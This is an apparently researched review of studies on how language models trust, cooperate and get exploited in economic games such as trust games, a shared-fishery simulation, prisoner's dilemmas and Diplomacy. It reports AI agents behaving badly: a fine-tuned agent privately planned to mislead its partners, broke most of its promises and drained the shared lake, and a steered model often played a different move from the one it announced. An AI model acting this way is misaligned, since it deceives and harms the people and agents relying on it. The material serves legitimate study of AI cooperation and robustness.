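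But the models' choices do not fully follow from their expectations. Both kinds of model said they expected an AI user with a generous record to return about $15 if sent all $10. A player who believed that and wanted money should send the full amount, yet the antisocial models sent $3.7. It is also hard to explain sending $7.2 to a device that had returned little as selfishness, since most of the tripled money would go to someone else.

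Prosocial fine-tuning made the models more willing to trust, but it did not make them better at judging whom to trust. They sent nothing to a person after three exploitative exchanges but $4.3 after ten, which is strange because the longer record gave them more reason for caution.

Without a record, prosocial Qwen sent more than antisocial Qwen to an unfamiliar person, but both sent more than the original model. The effect was clearer in OLMo, which sent an unfamiliar person $2.3 before the extra training, $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training. Antisocial OLMo expected slightly more money back than prosocial OLMo did, so lower expectations cannot explain why it sent less.

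### One agent in a shared fishery

Kumar and colleagues also ran the 12-month GovSim fishery, telling each of the five agents to maximise its long-term income. Fine-tuning on documents had made the models prone to answering in the wrong format, so the team first briefly trained every model, including the original Qwen, to use tools. This reduced the format errors but did not eliminate them.

| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months | Average catch per agent |
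|---|---|---|---|
| Five original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 112.6 tons |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 108.6 tons |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 33.8 tons |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 81.7 tons |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20.2 tons |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group. In the first month it caught 23.3 tons on average, while the original agents took the sustainable 10 tons each. In all 15 runs, its private notes from that month contained a plan to mislead the others. It broke 82 per cent of the promises it made about its next catch.

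In one run, the antisocial agent caught 25 tons in the first month, and the lake recovered only to 70 tons. The agent then proposed a limit of 15 tons each. The others accepted, although five catches of 15 tons total 75, more than the lake held. The next month it asked for 25 tons again and the other four asked for a total of 46, which emptied the lake. Even if the antisocial agent had asked for only 7 tons, its sustainable share at that point, the stock would have fallen to 34 tons after breeding. The original agents had sustained the lake among themselves, but they could not adjust their catch after one member had overfished.

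The antisocial agent also did badly for itself. The published figures for total catch and inequality imply that it caught an average of at most about 60 tons, around half of what each agent caught in a group made up only of original models. Its training had made it exploitative but not good at maximising long-term income.

The agent's private notes suggest how the training documents affected its play. In the run with the 15-ton limit, it wrote that "the central regularity of this environment" was that participants sought an unfair edge. One of the training articles used the phrase "central regularity" about how people use AI. The model seems to have applied a claim about AI users to the fishermen, including itself. It could also have been imitating the style of those documents, but its catches matched the plan.

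The prosocial results are less encouraging than the one-agent test suggests. Groups of five prosocial agents lasted much longer than antisocial groups, but fewer than half reached month 12, whereas groups of the original model always did. A lone prosocial agent may have done well partly because its four original partners kept to a sustainable catch. Negotiation made up 36 per cent of discussion turns in the prosocial groups, compared with 79 per cent in the original groups. The training may have made the agents less able to cooperate even as it encouraged goodwill. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the training lowered scores on some standard benchmarks and that remaining format failures could have contributed to the results.

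The 15 runs in each trained condition come from three separately trained copies, each simulated five times, so they are not 15 independent tests of the training. The OLMo replication is also weaker. A single antisocial OLMo agent had a similar effect, but groups of the original OLMo collapsed half the time without one, so there was less cooperation to destroy.

### Distrust or a change of character?

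The antisocial documents might have changed the models' play by teaching the models to expect exploitation and protect themselves. They might also have given the models a more exploitative character, either by describing so much bad behaviour or by weakening the assistant persona.

Antisocial Qwen's responses to ordinary requests suggest that distrust is only part of the explanation. It attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2 per cent. But it also helped more with malicious requests than the original model did, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.03 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (direct help). Suspicion alone should have made it more reluctant to help with them. It had the highest score on a test of Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits as well.

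To test the role of the persona, the researchers used the assistant axis, a direction in a model's activations that Lu and colleagues (2026) identified. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its default assistant character. All four kinds of document training moved Qwen away from that character, and antisocial training moved it the furthest.

Kumar and colleagues then capped the drift by adjusting the activations whenever they moved too far from the assistant end of the axis. The models' answers about users stayed the same, and the amounts they sent barely changed. If antisocial training reduced trust mainly by pushing Qwen out of its assistant persona, the cap should have brought the antisocial and prosocial models closer together.

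This is evidence against a pure persona account, in which the helpful assistant is cooperative and anything that weakens that character makes the model less cooperative. The models could still send different amounts of money when the cap held them closer to the assistant character, so what they had learned about people seems to have affected their choices in some way other than by weakening that character.

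Two other interventions had equally small effects. Steering Qwen along a direction built from other roles and traits, from caregivers and altruists to saboteurs and spies, changed transfers by at most 9 cents. Steering it towards or away from negative emotion changed transfers by at most 13 cents, except at strengths well beyond the natural difference between the models. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that features related to strategy affected Llama's generosity much more than emotional ones.

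The persona could still matter in ways these tests miss. A model's character may not lie along one direction, and a cap in the later layers may come after earlier layers have shaped the choice. Kumar and colleagues say their results do not rule out a persona mechanism.

They also trained copies on other documents to find out which part of the antisocial collection mattered. One collection kept users' bad motives but left out descriptions of how AI assistants behave. A single agent trained on it still prevented all 15 groups from reaching month 12, so the models were not just copying misbehaving assistants.

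Another collection described misaligned AI systems instead of malicious users. When one agent in each group was trained on it, 5 of 15 groups reached month 12. That agent often overfished too. But in its private notes it never wrote a plan to mislead the others and almost always described its own catch as cooperative, so a harmful catch does not show that an agent is hostile.

Gloomy text alone does not explain the distrust either, since models trained on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault did not come to see users as manipulative. However, the researchers could not get meaningful fishery results from these models, so this control covers only part of the behaviour.

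### Could this explain commercial assistants?

Fine-tuning can raise or lower trust without changing a model's size, as the OLMo transfers show most clearly, so capability cannot be the only influence on cooperation. It is less certain that prosocial fine-tuning can improve a model that already cooperates well, since the prosocial Qwen managed the lake worse than the original Qwen did.

Small amounts of text may be enough to change what a model expects of people. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen on text that was 1 per cent antisocial documents (equivalent to about 360 documents) and otherwise ordinary web text. Qwen then endorsed the antisocial account 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent after training on web text alone. But its behaviour did not closely match its beliefs. It sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 when 1 per cent of the text was antisocial and $3.51 when all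 of it was.

Unlike this experiment, a developer's training run mixes many views of people in proportions that nobody outside the company knows, and its documents about AI users would not all come at the end, after the model had become an assistant. The experiment's four collections also each presented a single motive as predominant, which real reporting seldom does. Every leading commercial model the researchers surveyed gave legitimate self-advancement as the most common motive. None expressed the bleak view produced by antisocial training or the optimistic view produced by the prosocial documents.

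Results from the same survey method hint that a developer's own training can change these expectations. An early OLMo checkpoint, with just enough conversational training to answer the questions, emphasised task completion as users' main motive, while the final instruction-tuned version emphasised self-advancement. The comparison does not show whether this change in what the model expects of people altered its cooperation.

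All of these experiments also used models that had already been through post-training (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct), so they show how further fine-tuning can change an assistant's disposition, not where that disposition came from. Finding the original source would require repeating a developer's training without one component, such as preference optimisation or a particular kind of text, and then testing both versions on the same games. Outsiders could do this with OLMo, because its developers publish their training data and methods, but only the developer could do it for most commercial assistants.

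## Testing whether cooperative models can be exploited

Kumar and colleagues' prosocial models still sent money to partners after ten exploitative exchanges, which suggests that a model trained to be trusting may be easy to exploit. Self-play can hide this weakness, so testing for it requires an opponent designed to defect.

### Two opponents and three measurements

The simplest such opponent is a constant defector, a program that defects in every round. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates against it earns 0 points while the program earns 5. If the player defects, each earns 1. Cooperating therefore earns the player 1 point less than defecting would, and earns the opponent 4 more.

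A late defector cooperates at first, then defects for the rest of the game. Playing against one tests whether an opponent's good record makes the model slow to react. The table gives expected total points over ten rounds, with the late defector starting to defect in round 6. The third player cooperates in round 1. After that, it cooperates 92.8 per cent of the time if its opponent cooperated in the previous round and 4.5 per cent of the time if its opponent defected. These were Claude Opus 4.6's average rates in Affonso's experiments.

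| Player | Constant defector: player, opponent | Late defector: player, opponent | Opponent's points if it always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0, 50 | 15, 40 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | 9, 14 | 19, 24 | 30 |
| Cooperates first, then follows Opus 4.6's rates | 8.6, 15.6 | 19.5, 23.6 | 28.1 |
| Tosses a coin | 5, 30 | 22.5, 22.5 | 15 |
| Always defects | 10, 10 | 30, 5 | 0 |

The test should measure how often the model cooperates after a defection and how many points it loses against a constant defector. The loss is the gap between the model's score and the 10 points it could have earned by always defecting. Tit for tat loses 1 point because it opens with cooperation. The player with Opus 4.6's cooperation rates loses 1.4 points, and the unconditional cooperator loses all 10.

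The third measurement is how much the opponent gains by defecting instead of cooperating. An opponent that always defects scores 20 points more against an unconditional cooperator than it would by cooperating, but 16 fewer against tit for tat and about 12 fewer against the player with Opus 4.6's rates. Cooperation with the latter two players can last because defecting against them lowers the opponent's score.

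A researcher needs to measure both the model's loss to a defecting opponent and the opponent's gain from defecting. A player that always defects loses nothing to a constant defector, but its opponent still does better by defecting, because cooperating would earn the opponent nothing. The test should also include an opponent that always cooperates, to distinguish a model that has learned to protect itself from one that defects against everyone.

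### How models respond to defection

Of the 25 models that Affonso tested, 20 cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time with an opponent that had just defected, and the highest rate was 24.1 per cent. The table shows eight of the models. The last two columns give the opponent's expected points per round once play is under way, calculated by applying each model's rates to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponent's points if it always cooperates | Opponent's points if it always defects |
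|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

The most cooperative models were not the easiest to exploit. The four frontier Claude models cooperated most often overall, but after only 4 to 9 per cent of defections. Ministral, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 cooperated much less overall, but did so after more than a fifth of defections. Reasoning did not consistently protect models either, since R1 cooperated after 22.8 per cent of defections, compared with 8.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

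Llama 3.3 was the only model that cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso warns that an opponent could learn to defect to get Llama to cooperate. On these figures, constant defection would earn the opponent about 1.5 more points a round than constant cooperation. But most of that advantage comes from Llama's low overall cooperation rate. Against a player that cooperated 20 per cent of the time whatever its opponent did, defecting would still earn 1.2 more points a round.

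Llama's reversed response may also be a product of averaging, because Affonso calculated these rates across ten games and many opponents. If Llama cooperated more in the games where its opponents defected more, the combined rates would show this pattern even if it never reacted to a defection. Llama 3.3 cooperated fully in three of the four games in *The Memory Curse*, so its low cooperation rate here may depend on the set-up.

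The other rates are averaged in the same way, so they are a limited guide to how a model would respond to a constant defector. A model may forgive one defection more readily than the ninth in a row. The estimates for frontier models are also based on few decisions. Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5 per cent comes from 179 decisions, so it cooperated after a defection about eight times.

Affonso argues that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 per cent keep the Claude models from becoming permanently stuck in mutual defection, but such rates would not reliably prevent this in a ten-round game. A player that forgives 4.5 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance of cooperating at least once in the nine rounds after an opening defection. Opus 4.6 therefore resists exploitation well, but it could take a long time to restore cooperation after a mistake.

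Testing a model only against a constant defector can also miss weaknesses. Given GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rates, an opponent that always defected would earn 1.73 points a round instead of 2.02, but one that alternated between cooperating and defecting would earn about 2.12. GPT-4o Mini would often cooperate in the rounds when this opponent defected, because the opponent had cooperated in the round before. Alternating would not work against Opus 4.6, which responds more sharply to each move.

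### Cooperating in the last round

A late defector can wait until the final round, when the model can no longer respond. Affonso's games had a known length of ten rounds, and the models differed greatly in how they played the last one.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
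| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

According to research that Affonso cites, people typically cooperate in the last round of such games 10 to 20 per cent of the time. In that round, three of the Claude models cooperated far more often, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, whereas the Gemini models build trust and then exploit it. He acknowledges that the Claude models may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. GPT-4.1 also stopped cooperating almost completely in the last round, so the Gemini pattern is not unique to Google's models.

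Opus 4.6 may have treated the last round like any other, cooperating with opponents that had just cooperated and defecting against the rest. At its usual rates, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in round 10 if about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Its last-round rate therefore does not mean that it cooperated with defectors.

Affonso describes only the Claude pattern as "robust to endgame exploitation". This is true for Opus 4.6's partner, which is less likely to be betrayed at the end, but Opus 4.6 itself is easier to betray. A partner that expects it to cooperate in round 10 can defect and earn 5 points instead of 3, leaving Opus 4.6 with nothing. The experiment did not test this, because none of the 13 fixed strategies used in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated steadily and then deliberately defected at the end.

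Cooperating in the last round exposes a model to exploitation, but it can still be worthwhile if the partner knows how the model plays. Suppose a model plays tit for tat in all ten rounds. The partner's best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns the partner 32 points and the model 27.

Now suppose the model plays tit for tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. Because the model will defect in round 10 whatever the partner does, the partner's best reply is to start defecting in round 9, one round earlier than if the model played tit for tat throughout. The partner then earns 30 points, and the model gets only 25.

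This advantage disappears if the partner can't predict the model's last move. Against a partner that cooperates to the end, a model that defects in round 10 earns 32 points, compared with 30 for one that keeps cooperating. Whether last-round cooperation is a weakness therefore depends on how well the partner knows the model, and partners have many chances to learn how a widely used model plays.

### When games are very short

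The clearest case of a cooperative model losing to less cooperative ones comes from older models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models and programs such as tit for tat and grim trigger in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They prompted the models to maximise their total score and told them the chance that the game would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent depending on the tournament.

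Most tournaments began with 24 players, two of each kind. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and strategies with higher average scores received more places in the next phase. The number of places depended on the square of a strategy's score relative to the average, so a strategy that scored 1.4 times the average roughly doubled its number of players.

The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

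| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

When the chance of the game ending after each round was 75 per cent, both copies of GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. Gemini grew from 2 players to 16, and the other 8 places went to a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting. Gemini had made the better choice, because with only a 25 per cent chance of another round, defecting scores higher than cooperating even against grim trigger.

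GPT-4o mini's behaviour probably changed less in this tournament than Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest when they say its cooperation "skyrocketed". These games lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves. A model that always opened by cooperating and sometimes retaliated later would have a higher cooperation rate in shorter games, even with the same strategy.

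GPT-4o mini's elimination is also weak evidence of how it responds to defection. Tit for tat and its more forgiving variant disappeared in the same phase, and grim trigger disappeared one phase later. All three strategies open by cooperating, and most games ended before they could retaliate. GPT-4o mini's mistake was to keep offering cooperation when another round was unlikely.

GPT-4o mini's generosity was less of a disadvantage in longer games. It grew from two players to three when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, and kept its two places at 25 per cent. In a final tournament between GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and two programs, all three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of moves. Claude was the most cooperative by a small margin and grew from four players to five, whereas GPT-4o mini fell to three. Each tournament ran only once, so changes of one or two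 places could be due to chance.

Some forgiveness can help a player. In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing a player that moved at random. The version of tit for tat that forgives 10 per cent of defections grew from two players to four, while ordinary tit for tat stayed at two. Against a constant defector, a player that forgives this often loses less than 1 point over ten rounds by doing so, so a good test of exploitability should not treat every forgiven defection as a failure.

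The models may have played differently partly because Gemini thought more often about when the game would end. In their explanations, Gemini considered how many rounds might remain 94 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for OpenAI's models, according to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*. The chance of ending was the same after every round, so although the article describes players approaching a final round, the only ending they could count down to was a cap of 30 rounds, which few games reached.

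These results are a poor guide to newer models from the same companies. GPT-4o mini also forgave more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's experiments, cooperating after 18.3 per cent of defections compared with 11.1 per cent. But GPT-5 Mini cooperated after only 2.8 per cent of defections and 10.5 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves, so it would be hard to exploit but equally hard to cooperate with.

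### One exploiter among seven players

Resisting exploitation takes more skill when a player has to notice a threat, prepare a defence and coordinate with others. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. Standard Diplomacy has one winner, but in this version each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Players therefore do best if they all disarm, but a disarmed player is easy to invade.

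The researchers showed that disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, if the others punish anyone who attacks. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points, but the players must then be able to rearm and coordinate a response. The strategy can fail if they disarm two years before the end, because an attacker can seize territory when the others have too little time to retaliate, much as a player can defect without punishment in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

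To test the models, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that first plays like the other GPT-4 agents. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it attacks using a program trained by reinforcement learning to win standard Diplomacy. When it has captured more than ten supply centres, or when two years remain, it goes back to playing like GPT-4 so it can disarm and collect points.

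The exploiter's gain is its score minus what the same country earned when all seven players used the tested model. A single exploiter profited from the others. With two exploiters, the measured gain was smaller because they had to share the captured territory and the researchers counted only the less successful one's gain.

The models' failures involved both their disposition and a lack of skill. Mukobi and colleagues call the models "extremely dovish and credulous". They left territory undefended, disarmed while their neighbours were behaving aggressively, and failed to organise a joint response. They also kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began.

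But the exploiter was a program trained for this kind of war and had much more military skill, so a model could understand the threat and still lose. The attacks were much less effective when the researchers prompted language models to act as exploiters instead.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters and reported the largest gain among a few sets, which tends to exaggerate the result. The models date from 2023, so the experiment is most useful as a design for testing newer ones. It also shows why success in self-play is weak evidence of safety, since GPT-4 scored highest of the tested models when it played copies of itself.

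### Turning up agreeableness

If "helpful" means agreeable, making a model more agreeable should make it easier to exploit. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*. They used activation steering to push Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a 12-billion-parameter model, towards or away from five personality traits while it played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas.

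Without steering, the model was not easily exploited. Its median cooperation rate against a constant defector was zero, and in the median game against a random opponent it retaliated after every defection. Steering it towards agreeableness raised its median cooperation rate with the constant defector to 44 per cent and lowered its median retaliation rate against random opponents from 100 to 25 per cent.

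The payoffs were years in prison. If both players defected, each served three years. If only one defected, it served none and the other served five. Against an opponent that always defected, the agreeable model, with its cooperation rate of 44 per cent, would serve 8.8 more years over ten rounds than if it had always defected, and its opponent would serve 13.2 fewer.

When both players were agreeable, the same change reduced their combined years in prison by 60 per cent compared with two unsteered models. That is close to the largest improvement possible in this game, because two players who always cooperate serve 67 per cent fewer years than two who always defect. The agreeable model was also more honest. When players announced their moves in advance, the unsteered model made a different move from the one it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Steering reduced this to zero against an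 altruistic opponent and 10 per cent against a selfish one.

Ong and colleagues conclude that agreeableness improves cooperation but increases the risk of exploitation. Their results support this for one model at one steering strength. However, their prompt named the actions "cooperate" and "defect", so steering towards agreeableness may have increased cooperation partly by making the friendlier word more likely.

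The experiment also does not show that ordinary post-training makes models exploitable. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct had already had assistant training, yet it almost never cooperated with the opponent that always defected until the researchers changed its activations. High agreeableness can make a model exploitable, but assistant training does not always make a model that agreeable.

### Giving away more than half

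Some models give up money before their opponent has done anything. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to split sums from $10 to $10,000 in an ultimatum game with only one offer. The models played either for themselves or as advisers to a person. They also stated the smallest share they would accept as responders.

| Model | Average share offered | Smallest acceptable share |
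|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |

People usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. Araujo and Uhlig call offers clearly above half an "altruistic mode" and suggest that RLHF may have made some models too polite to be good economic agents. The experiment cannot test that explanation because none of the six models is a base model. GPT-5 mini made the lowest offers even though it has also been through post-training.

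The average can mislead. For example, the researchers estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself, but only about 20 per cent when it advised a person. This looks more like help for whoever had asked for advice than like general politeness. A model can therefore be generous with its own imaginary money and still protect a user's interests.

The models often explained their generosity as a way to avoid rejection. In one answer, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. This is poor strategy, since the other player would almost certainly have accepted an even split. It suggests that some apparent altruism comes from misjudging the other player. The answer format may also have inflated some offers. Models had to state how much to "keep" and how much to "distribute", but the prompt had used "distribute" for the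 whole sum.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the possible payoff the models gave up. They assumed that people would reject offers below 25 per cent and that an AI responder would accept the same minimum as the model making the offer. On these assumptions, Llama 3.3 gave up 96 per cent of the possible payoff through generosity when it played for itself against another AI. Gemma lost the entire possible payoff by offering too little. When advising one person how to divide money with another, it recommended offers that the researchers assumed people would reject.

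The responder results show a different kind of exploitability, one that doesn't require generosity. A player that always takes the best immediate payoff is easy to exploit when its opponent moves first. GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook strategy of accepting any positive amount, with an average minimum of 0.2 per cent, or 2 cents out of $10, so a proposer who knew this could keep almost everything. Mistral's minimum was nearly half. It would lose money by rejecting a lower offer, but its minimum would discourage any proposer who knew it from making one.

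### Training cooperation that withstands defectors

A model that is too generous needs to make its cooperation depend on how its partner behaves, without becoming more selfish. Ordinary reinforcement learning can easily make it too selfish. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that models inclined to cooperate learned to exploit their partners when trained to maximise their own payoffs in social dilemmas. The paper's alternative is Advantage Alignment, a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for how each player's actions affect the other over the course of a game.

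The method starts with an action's advantage, which is how much more the action earns over the rest of the game than the player would expect on average from the same position. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with one that also includes the partner's advantage. In simplified form, the new number for round t is

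A*ₜ = Aₜ + β × Sₜ × Bₜ

Here Aₜ is the player's advantage in that round, and Bₜ is the partner's. Sₜ is the sum of the player's advantages from earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less. β sets the weight of the second part.

If the game has gone better than expected for the player, Sₜ is positive, and the training favours actions that help the partner. If it has gone worse than expected, Sₜ is negative, and the training favours actions that hurt the partner.

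Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the player and +3 for the partner, defecting has an advantage of +1 for the player and −3 for the partner, and β is 0.5. The training then uses the following numbers.

| How earlier rounds went for the player | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected (S = 2) | −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 × (−3) = −2 |
| Worse than expected (S = −2) | −1 + 0.5 × (−2) × 3 = −4 | 1 + 0.5 × (−2) × (−3) = 4 |

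Training makes the player more likely to cooperate after good treatment and to defect after bad treatment. The reward doesn't have to specify tit for tat for this to happen. A partner that is also learning then gets better results by treating the player well, which gives it an incentive to cooperate.

A utilitarian reward, which adds up both players' points, would favour cooperation however badly the partner behaved. Advantage Alignment avoids this because its weight on the partner's interests can become negative.

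In the experiments, models trained with Advantage Alignment earned more together than models trained in the ordinary way, and they resisted greedy partners. This is good evidence that training can increase cooperation without making a model easy to exploit. However, the method requires the partner's payoffs during training, and those may be hard to measure outside a game.

It also may not protect a model from a partner that defects only in the last round. If the partner has cooperated for nine rounds, Sₜ is likely to be positive in the tenth, so the training still favours cooperation and the partner could exploit the model once. Testing the trained model against partners that start defecting in different rounds would show whether it loses only the last round or also reacts slowly to earlier defections.
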